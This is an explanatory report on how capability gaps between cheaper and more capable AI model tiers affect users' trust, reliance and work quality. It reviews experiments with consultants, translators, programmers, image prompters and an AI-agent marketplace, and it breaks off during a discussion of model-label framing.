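# How Capability Gaps Between AI Model Tiers Affect User Trust and Reliance

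## What are model tiers and add-ons, and how are trust and reliance measured?

A model tier is a model's place in a range that its developer orders by ability and usually by price. The models are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer questions, write documents and code, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell several, from small, cheap ones to large, expensive ones, and build search and other tools around them. A capability gap is the difference in measured performance between two models on the same tasks. Users rarely see this gap directly. They see answers, which tend to be fluent at every tier, and must decide which to believe, check or discard. Experiments can test whether those decisions match what the systems can do, but this requires careful definitions.

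### Why companies sell several tiers

Customers want low cost, high speed and high ability, but no model offers the best of all three. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a guide on an Anthropic developer site, describes four generally available models and the work that suits each.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Suggested work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | Sorting, tagging and extracting text in bulk |
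| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | Bug fixes, everyday documents and other well-defined jobs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Most coding and knowledge work |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | The hardest technical projects and long unattended runs |

Tokens are the word fragments companies use to meter text. The Haiku and Sonnet prices come from Anthropic's product pages, *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5*. The Opus price is for Amazon's cloud service and comes from *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, by the software developer Bien. The Fable price follows from Osmani's remark that Opus costs half as much as Fable. The price rises eightyfold from the lowest tier to the highest. A firm sorting millions of customer messages has good reason to use Haiku, since one misfiled message does little harm, but a firm rebuilding its main database has good reason to choose a more capable model.

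Most of these models also have an effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Haiku at each setting to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The lowest setting took 7 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent, while the highest took just over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. Extra effort helps when a task needs longer reasoning or more checking, but as Osmani warns, it cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. An experiment that reports the model but not the effort setting therefore describes only part of what people used.

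Amazon's Ergo, a model released on 1 December 2026 that customers can download and run themselves, is a current example of a capability gap and its price. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65.4% of a set of software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of training, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division says this is a tenth of Opus's cost and that Ergo works about 3.5 times as fast.

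Opus costs about ten times as much as Ergo per task, but the gap is smaller per success because Ergo fails more often. If Opus costs about $14 per task, each passed task costs roughly $16.50 with Opus and $2.16 with Ergo, a ratio of a little under eight. These figures leave out the time people spend finding failures, of which there are about 35 in every 100 tasks with Ergo and about 15 with Opus. The Rundown AI likewise advises teams to count retries and human review. How much a weaker model saves therefore depends partly on how well its users notice its mistakes.

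The gap also changes with the task. Amazon reports that Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus on DeepSWE, a public coding test (74.2% to 71.3%), but that Opus led on Terminal-Bench Science (61.2% to 21.3%). The order can flip even within one company's range. Fable is priced above Opus, yet it scored below Opus on Amazon's software tasks, at 78.7%, and above it on Amazon's set of very long tasks, by 72.6% to 60.1%. Costs vary as well. When Bien had Ergo and Opus turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary, Opus cost $1.04, three to five times Ergo's $0.21 to $0.35, and returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20. A tier is therefore a rough guide to ability, and users who expect the more expensive model to be better at everything will sometimes be mistaken.

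### How users meet a tier, and what add-ons change

Developers usually choose a model by name, but people who open a chatbot often have less information about which model they are using. For example, two ChatGPT users can both be using GPT-6 but have different models. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported that when OpenAI extended GPT-6 to everyone in October 2026, paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, while people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan got GPT-6 Luna.

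The labels in ChatGPT's menu describe effort more than models. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Sol runs the Instant, Medium, High and Extra High settings, but Pro uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Free users have a Think button for harder questions, which gives them more reasoning from a Luna model, not access to Sol. One step along the menu may therefore change the tier or only the effort.

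Routing is when the product, rather than the user, chooses which model answers a request. In March 2026 OpenAI began switching paying users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit on a larger model, but left it out of the menu, so users could not select it themselves. In mid-2026 OpenAI let users turn on or off automatic switching between a fast model and a slower, more thorough one. The current Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer moves complex requests to a higher level, though OpenAI still allows automatic switches for safety. On Business accounts, automatic reasoning can run while the menu still reads Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

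A single conversation can also use several models. Since September 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT Voice, its spoken mode, use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, but the user hears the same voice throughout.

An add-on is a feature built around a model that changes what the model can do or show. With web search, the most familiar add-on, the product fetches pages and gives their text to the model, which can then answer questions about events after its training. Intelligent UI, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-6, lets ChatGPT mix text with charts and interactive elements, so it mainly changes how an answer looks. Comparing a model with and without an add-on on the same tasks shows a capability gap, just as comparing two models does.

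More capable tiers do not always come with more add-ons. OpenAI offers Intelligent UI from Instant through Extra High but not with Pro. In the mid-2026 menu, Pro also lacked apps, memory, image generation and the Canvas editing space. A subscriber who moved up to Pro, the most capable model, lost these tools and could do worse on a task that needed them.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT on a five-point scale. Reliance is what a person does with the output, whether that is accepting, editing, checking or rejecting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist on separating trust from reliance.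 A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied on the tool, regardless of how much they trust it.

Trust and reliance tend to rise and fall together. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases with help from a simulated AI assistant and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. The doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone with a deadline may accept an answer they half doubt, and someone who thinks highly of a system may still check it when the stakes are high. Researchers therefore can't use a trust questionnaire in place of a record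 of what people did.

Calibration is the match between how reliable a user thinks a system is and how reliable it is. Where researchers ask for an estimate of accuracy, the error is a simple subtraction:

calibration error = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

Suppose someone expects both Ergo and Opus to pass 75% of Amazon's software tasks. That person overestimates Ergo by about 10 points, underestimates Opus by about 10, and misses the 20-point gap between them. The errors cancel when averaged, which makes the person look perfectly calibrated, so a study of tiers has to report each model separately. Researchers cannot calculate these errors by subtracting a model's pass rate from a trust rating, because a rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean that the person expects the model to be right 70% of the time.

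Dependence is lasting reliance that becomes visible when the tool is gone, as lost performance, lost skill or unwillingness to work without it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this pattern from overreliance on a particular occasion, and either can occur without the other. For example, a person might accept only correct answers for a year and still lose the ability to produce them without the tool.

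### Counting mistakes

To measure reliance, Srinivasan and Thomason have people answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then ask for a final decision. They count only the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's answer differ, since agreement gives no sign of who influenced whom. Three rates follow:

- **Switch rate** = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements
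- **Overreliance** = switches to a wrong AI answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI is wrong
- **Underreliance** = refusals to switch to a right AI answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI is right

Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with a user. The user switches to the AI's answer in 42 of those 70 cases, and in 12 of the 30 where the AI is wrong. Now suppose the same user gets a better model, which is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, and the user's two error rates stay the same.

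| Per 100 disagreements | AI right in 70 | AI right in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a right answer | 42 | 54 |
| Refusals of a right answer | 28 | 36 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 12 | 4 |
| Refusals of a wrong answer | 18 | 6 |
| Switch rate | 54% | 58% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 40% | 40% |
| Share of switches that are mistakes | 22% | 7% |

The user is no more discerning than before: 40% of wrong advice still gets through. There is simply less wrong advice. Mistaken switches fall from 12 to 4, and from 22% of all switches to 7%, so an unchanged overreliance rate can hide a large fall in the harm that bad advice does. In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of disagreements, and *o* and *u* stand for the overreliance and underreliance rates, the share of switches that are mistakes is

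(1 − *p*) × *o* ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *o* + *p* × (1 − *u*)]

But users refuse more right answers with the stronger model, 36 instead of 28. If each question has only two possible answers, every such refusal is a final mistake, so the total is 40 with either model (12 + 28 with the weaker one, 4 + 36 with the stronger one). Someone who treats the two models exactly alike therefore makes different mistakes, but just as many per disagreement. If underreliance fell to 20% with the stronger model, the total would drop to 22.

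The share of disagreements in which an AI is right also differs from its overall accuracy. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's tasks, people chose between two answers to school science questions. They were right 67% of the time alone, and one simulated assistant was right 71% of the time. If the two make their errors independently, they disagree on about 43 questions in 100, and the assistant is right in only 55% of those. It would need an overall accuracy of about 83% to be right in 70% of disagreements with these participants, and about 95% to be right in 90%. People who check an assistant's advice against their own answer therefore find it less impressive than its benchmark score suggests.

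This method needs questions with a known answer and people who commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Most chatbot use meets neither condition, because output may be partly right or a matter of taste, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, and few people write their own draft first. Many studies therefore show the AI's output at once and measure how much of the wrong material remains in the finished work. Their overreliance rates include errors that people would have made unaided, so they are not directly comparable with rates based only on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

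### Three study designs

The most direct way to find out whether a capability gap affects users is to randomly assign them to a weaker or stronger model and give everyone the same tasks. With enough participants, a difference between the groups in quality of work, trust or reliance is an effect of the model. It is harder to establish which feature of the model caused the difference, because a stronger model may be more accurate and also write longer, more polished answers. The result also depends on the tasks. An experiment with Ergo and Opus could find a large gap or almost none, based on which coding test it resembled. If participants can see the models' names, the names may also cause some of the effect.

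To isolate the effect of a model's name, researchers keep the model fixed and change only its description. Half the participants might read that they are using a company's best model and half that they are using its basic one, though both groups use the same model. Any difference between the groups then comes from the framing, meaning what people were told about the model beforehand. A model is oversold if it is described as a higher tier than its true one, and undersold if it is described as a lower tier. This design cannot show how people respond to a real difference in quality, and a label's effect in a half-hour session may weaken after a month of use. Some experiments vary both the model and the label, so researchers can compare the size of the two effects in the same group of people.

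Surveys and usage records of ordinary use can cover real stakes, habits that form over months, and people's own choice of tier, which short experiments cannot. But researchers do not assign people to groups in these studies, so causes are hard to identify. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5 on average, against 2.85 for less frequent users. Those who said they understood how language models work averaged 3.06, against 3.35 for the rest. Use may build trust, or trusting students may use ChatGPT more, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey taken at one moment. Comparisons between subscribers and free users have the same problem, since people who pay for a better model probably differ from those who do not in their work, income and interest in AI. Experiments can have this problem too. Srinivasan and Thomason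 did not assign doctors to high or low trust, so a doctor who reported high trust may just have watched the assistant get several cases right, or have been less sure of the diagnosis to begin with.

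## How much of a better model's advantage shows up in people's work?

When researchers randomly assign people to a weaker or a stronger model, the gap between the two groups is often much smaller than the gap between the models. One ratio makes the experiments easier to compare:

share passed on = difference between the two groups' results ÷ difference between the two models' results on their own

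If a stronger model scores 20 points higher than a weaker one when each works alone, and its users score 5 points higher than the weaker model's users, a quarter of the advantage shows up in people's work. The share would be 100% if everyone handed in what the model wrote. It falls when people correct the weaker model's mistakes, which improves their work, but also when they make the stronger model's answers worse. It can exceed 100% when people learn to get more out of the better model.

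### Consultants, analysts and managers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI. Nearly 80% had at least three years' experience. Each did a task from their own profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. One task asked consultants to plan a skincare brand's response to a viral complaint, and another asked managers to choose a steel supplier. Participants earned $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded their work 5 or higher out of 7.

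Having any model at all raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and increased earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 146%. Most of the benefit came on analytical tasks, where grades rose by 0.82 points. On tasks that needed other tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet or extracting figures from long PDFs, grades rose by 0.27 points, which could be due to chance. Participants had only a text chat with little access to tools, so, as Merali notes, the results may understate what the models could do on such tasks.

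In Merali's main result on speed, each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. But that estimate includes the control group, which had no AI and which Merali treats as if it had a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Some of the 8% may therefore reflect the difference between having AI and not having it. A cleaner test compares only the people who had AI. Among them, ten times as much computing power in training the model went with 6.3% less time, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% less time to 6% more. It is therefore unclear whether stronger models made people faster than weaker ones did. Merali's split of the yearly gain, 56% from computing power and 44% from better algorithms, is just as uncertain.

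The results on quality are more surprising. For the analytical tasks, Merali also had graders mark answers that the models wrote alone.

| Analytical tasks | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

For each tenfold increase in computing power, the grades of models working alone rose by 0.51 points, while the grades of people using them fell by 0.03 points. People using weak models produced better work than the model did alone, but those using the strongest models produced worse.

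The data suggest that less than all of the better model's advantage shows up in people's work, but the exact share is uncertain. The estimate for people with AI, taken at face value, puts the share at zero. However, it is based on only 167 pieces of work, and its 95% interval runs from −0.33 to +0.27. The upper end is about half of the models' own 0.51, so the data fit anything from no benefit to roughly half of the advantage.

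### Why did translators gain when consultants did not?

A year earlier, Merali (2024) had found that better models did improve people's work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 300 professional translators turned short English passages into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, again with one of 13 models or none. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the time per passage by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points out of 7, or 0.18 standard deviations. Translators who had been slow on a first passage without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for those who had been fast.

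Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The interval for the consulting study extends to +0.27 points, which just includes the translators' 0.25. In standard deviations, it extends to about 0.16, slightly below the translators' 0.18. The difference between the two results is therefore near the limit of what sampling error could produce, so it doesn't prove that they contradict each other.

Merali suggests that people settle for work that is good enough instead of getting the most from the tool. The pay rules count against the simplest version of this idea. The bonus started at a grade of 5, which the strongest models reached alone, so a person who wanted the bonus for the least effort could have submitted the model's answer unchanged. For grades to fall to 4.3, people must have rewritten the drafts, used only parts of them, or asked for them badly, for example by giving the model only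 half of the brief. A more plausible version is that people worked to their own standard and did not see that the model's draft was better than their own.

The chat-only interface is a good explanation for the weak results with spreadsheets and PDFs, but not for the results on the analytical tasks, because the same models received high grades on those tasks using text alone.

Grading noise is a poor explanation too. Random grading errors make a trend harder to measure, but they do not flatten it on average, and the same grading showed a clear rise in the models' own work from only 109 answers. Noise and sample size do help explain why the consulting estimate is so much less precise than the translation estimate, which drew on nearly 1,400 translations. Each translation's score was the average of three grades, from graders who earned more if they agreed with one another.

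The difference between the tasks probably matters more. A translator can paste in a paragraph, get a complete translation and check it line by line against the original. A consultant who gets a draft memo has to decide what to keep, what to add and whether the argument suits the client, and so has many more chances to make a good draft worse. The translators also rated their familiarity with AI tools higher, at 4.15 out of 5 against the consultants' 3.62. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly. The translation study also has no grades for the models' unaided work, so the translators may have lost part of the better model's advantage too.

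### Answering questions with GPT-4o or a much weaker model

Strong models do not always become less accurate when people use them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 test questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning into conversations between people and a chatbot. They found that a model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict its accuracy with users. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) used the answers of 667 participants to find out why. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

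Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o answered 71% and Llama answered 39%. Using GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and using Llama raised it by 16. The models were 32 points apart and the gains to their users were 8 points apart, so about a quarter of GPT-4o's advantage over Llama showed up in people's answers. The 8-point difference is uncertain because the ranges for the two estimates overlap.

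These gains raised people from the 55.5% baseline to roughly 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama. Both groups outperformed their model, Llama's users by a much wider margin. The gap between the models shrank in people's results mainly because people made up for the weaker model's failings, which helps anyone who wants to save money by using a small model.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people still went from a right answer alone to a wrong one with AI on 12.3% of questions when using Llama and 8.6% when using GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, most of these errors occurred even though the model's advice was correct, and more accurate advice could not have prevented those errors.

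How much people gained also depended on how well they worked with the model. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, and found a correlation of only 0.34 between the two. People whose prompts took account of what the model knew or needed to be told did better with AI but no better alone. This may be because clear prompts get better answers, whatever the writer was thinking. Skill at working with AI also helped more on questions the model tended to get right, and Riedl and Weidmann expect it to help more with stronger models.

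Being able to converse with the AI may have mattered. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's advice and explanation without being able to reply. People with AI achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing the better of the two answers, and they did worse than people without AI on every question the AI got wrong.

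Broader evidence is closer to the consulting result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with older systems. Humans working with AI did better than the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. GPT-4o's users are an exception. One likely reason is that their knowledge differed from the model's, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

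### Programming and searching documents

In programming, a model with a better benchmark score does not reliably save people correspondingly more time. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven models, either in a chat window or as autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds, CodeLlama 34B saved 64 and GPT-4o saved 60, though only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant. The smallest model, CodeLlama 7B, added 10 seconds. No model led people to complete significantly more tasks.

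The chat versions allow a closer comparison:

| Stronger and weaker model | Advantage on a coding benchmark | Time saved with the stronger model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B over CodeLlama 7B | 19% | 22.8% (2.8% to 38.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama 34B | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2% to 24.6%) |

The second step raised the benchmark score much more than the first but saved less time. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may stop being useful in practice. That is possible, but the intervals are wide enough that the second step could have saved as much time as the first. GPT-4o's users were not statistically significantly faster than GPT-3.5's, but the researchers added the GPT-4o group later and did not randomise it with the others.

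The setup also limited what a better model could do, because the models never saw the task description unless the programmer typed it in. This imitates real work, where much of what a programmer wants is not written down. Many participants complained that the AI lacked context, and these complaints were about as common with GPT-3.5 as with the weaker models.

Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, found a similar levelling off with document search. They had 112 people answer nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages, with help from a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Retrieval software found relevant passages in the manual and passed them to the model. Participants did not know which model they had. Those with the 8-billion and 70-billion models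 did about equally well, and both groups did better than those with the 3-billion model.

People using the models did better than the models alone, which the researchers tested by entering each question once. The improvement was largest for the two smaller models. Most participants also began by pasting in the question. When that failed, some split it into parts or found the right page themselves and gave it to the assistant. People can therefore close a gap between models by doing the work that the weaker model cannot, at least when they have the source in front of them. Although the study is recent, its models are old, so the result may not apply to small models released since.

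Some tasks may also be too easy for a stronger model to make a difference. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2023) tested a support bot that Microsoft's own software developers used for login and access problems, and measured how often they gave up on the bot and asked for a human engineer. The GPT bots cut this from 17.1% of sessions with an older menu-based bot to 7.9%. From July to October 2023, the researchers also randomly assigned sessions to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Users asked for an engineer in 17 of 203 sessions with GPT-3.5 (8.4%) and 19 of 190 with GPT-4 (10%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

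The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 was worth its higher price of 7.5 cents per question, compared with 0.3 cents for GPT-3.5. The 95% interval runs from about 4 percentage points fewer requests for an engineer with GPT-4 to 7 points more. If an engineer costs $60 an hour and spends the full 10 minutes allowed for each case, GPT-4 would pay for itself by preventing one request in about 140 questions, or 0.7 percentage points. The interval includes a reduction of that size, so a company could find no significant difference between two tiers and still lose money by choosing the cheaper one.

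### When people get more out of the better model

In image generation, by contrast, people did better with the newer model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a target picture using either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. Each person made at least ten attempts without knowing which model they had, and the best fifth earned a bonus that tripled their pay. A neural network scored how closely each image resembled the target. DALL-E 3's users scored 0.0164 higher, or 0.19 standard deviations.

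The researchers then ran the prompts again on the other model, so they could separate two effects:

total gain = gain from the model with the old prompts + gain from the new prompts

Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher when run on DALL-E 3, which is about half of the total gain. The other half came from people prompting the newer model differently. Their prompts were 24% longer and built more on their earlier attempts. The longer prompts brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, which apparently could not use the extra detail. Image models need prompts, so the gap between the models can't be measured without them. But if the gain with the old prompts is taken as that gap, people's total gain was nearly 200% of it.

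People here had two advantages over the consultants. They could see at once how close each image was to the target, and they could improve it only by improving the prompt, because they could not edit the image themselves.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its normal add-on, which OpenAI built to improve images by having GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it. Participants did not know about the rewriting, which often added details that were not in the target picture. The rewriting erased 58% of the benefit of having DALL-E 3.

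Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how much effort people put into a prompt. If θ is the model's capability, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort, the quality of the result is

quality = 1 − e^(−θ*sx*)

so that more effort always helps, but by less and less. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the best amount of effort is

*x* = ln(θ*s* ÷ *k*) ÷ θ*s*

They take this to mean that a better model leads people to try harder. The formula predicts this only when the best achievable trade-off leaves quality below about 63% of the maximum. Above that point, a better model makes less effort worthwhile. Quality still rises, but by less than it would if people kept up their effort, so less than 100% of the model's advantage shows up in their work. This fits both the image experiment, where results had plenty of room to improve, and tasks where the first answer already looks nearly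 finished. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that a more capable AI may not improve work if people respond by checking it less.

### Newer models and agents

Companies have since replaced nearly all of these models, but people using newer ones can still do worse than the models do alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners had long sessions with several leading models. They outperformed beginners without the models on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better still, with the main exception being a set of short-answer questions.

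Other things can hold people back in practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where access to models did not help beginners complete the main sequence of tasks, though it did help them get further through some procedures. Very few people completed the sequence with or without models, so the trial could have missed a benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Skills such as keeping samples sterile are easier to learn by watching someone, so a model that writes better explanations may not help much.

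AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, change what is left for people to do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which customer service workers had an agent that could take on some of their chats. Service became faster but lower in quality on the chats suitable for the agent, and both faster and better on the others.

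These three studies compare having AI with not having it, so they cannot show how much of one tier's advantage over another carries over to the finished work. The results for beginners in biology do show that people were still limiting what strong models achieved in 2026. This may become more common as models improve, because they will outperform their users on more tasks.

### What users have to go on

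People cannot easily learn about a capability gap when their results barely differ. In Merali's experiment, a consultant who moved from a weak model to the strongest one would, on average, have kept producing work that scored about 4.3 out of 7. Gaps were easier to see in the translators' grades and in the image scores from the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, which both rose with better models. But a person who uses only one model still has nothing to compare it with, and on many tasks people cannot quickly tell whether the answer was right.

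In two of the experiments, users' ratings put the models in the wrong order. The programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study worked faster with CodeLlama 34B than with CodeLlama 7B, yet they rated it less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 against 4.2. The larger model's autocomplete suggestions often seemed irrelevant, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds instead of 5. In Froma and colleagues' flight manual experiment, people rated the 8-billion-parameter model less reliable than the 70-billion-parameter one (3.4 out of 5 against 4.2), although both groups answered about equally well. The smallest model scored 3.8, even though its users got the fewest answers right. Nobody had told the participants which of their answers were correct.

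Someone who trusts two models equally may therefore be right that their work is equally good with either, while overlooking that one model is worse on its own. This mistake does little harm as long as they correct the weaker model's errors, but it becomes harmful if they start handing over whole tasks and leave the errors uncorrected.

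## Can users tell a weaker model from a stronger one, or do they go by the label?

Descriptions of a model clearly affect people's first impressions of it. The evidence on whether people notice real differences in quality is weaker, and it doesn't support the popular claim that they can't.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. The company turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent and gave them $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with anyone.

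Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one was real. The real one was an all-Opus market with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

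Anthropic randomly assigned people Haiku or Opus in the two mixed markets, so some people had Haiku in one and Opus in the other. This allowed Anthropic to compare how the same person did with each model. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
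| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences were sizable relative to the median item price of $12. People averaged between five and six deals per market, counting both purchases and sales. Someone whose Haiku agent closed five deals would have lost about $13 on prices alone and missed about two other deals. Some individual gaps were much larger. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

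Anthropic warns that the price estimates may exaggerate Opus's skill at bargaining, because they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. Whether the advantage came from bargaining or from finding a better buyer hardly matters to the person the agent represents, who benefits from both.

People could not make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style very well. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent wrote that way in listing after listing. An agent can therefore visibly follow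 its user's instructions and still get a poor price.

### Did people really fail to notice?

After the markets closed, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* went further, saying these people "had no idea they were losing out."

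The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people with the weaker model were at a disadvantage than that they failed to notice it. Anthropic also asked people to rank their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 35% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

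But a group of 28 is too small to show that people had no preference. The 95% interval for the share who would prefer the Opus result runs from about 42% to 76%. Even if 70% of people preferred it, a test with 28 people would reach significance only about half the time. For satisfaction ratings, Anthropic's estimate and p-value imply an interval for the difference from roughly 0.3 points lower with Opus to 0.7 points higher, so Opus users may have been noticeably happier with their deals.

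The fairness ratings have a different problem. Anthropic describes the ends of the scale as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If those parties are the buyer and the seller, averaging the ratings could hide unfair deals. Someone whose Haiku agent sold a bike too cheaply might answer 3, and someone whose Haiku agent paid too much for a lamp might answer 5. Their average would be 4, a perfectly fair score, even though both had noticed a bad deal. Separate averages for buyers and sellers would avoid this.

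It is also unclear whether the rankings show if people noticed a difference between the models. A person could see that Haiku got worse prices but still prefer its result because it included something they really wanted. More deals are not always better either. In the real market, an Opus agent bought one employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

The survey made differences between the agents easier to notice than they would normally be, because it showed people the results of all four markets, whereas a customer with one agent sees one result. But the differences were also harder to notice, or at least less likely to show up in the data, because nobody had a reason to suspect that the agents differed and only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. The participants were all Anthropic employees who had volunteered for a marketplace run by Claude, so they may also have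 been more forgiving than ordinary customers. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### When the description and the model disagree

Participants in Anthropic's market had no labels to go by. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied what happens when the label is wrong. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each of them one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The bottom, middle and top tiers were thus mostly successive generations, with larger gaps than a customer might find between neighbouring models in a current lineup.

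Participants saw a page introducing their model with a name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, oversold the model for another third (for example, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5), and undersold it for the rest. They then used the model for three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of letters. The best entry in each task earned a $10 bonus.

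The descriptions made a difference before anyone had typed a prompt:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. People who used chatbots often, or felt comfortable with them, showed no sign of being less affected.

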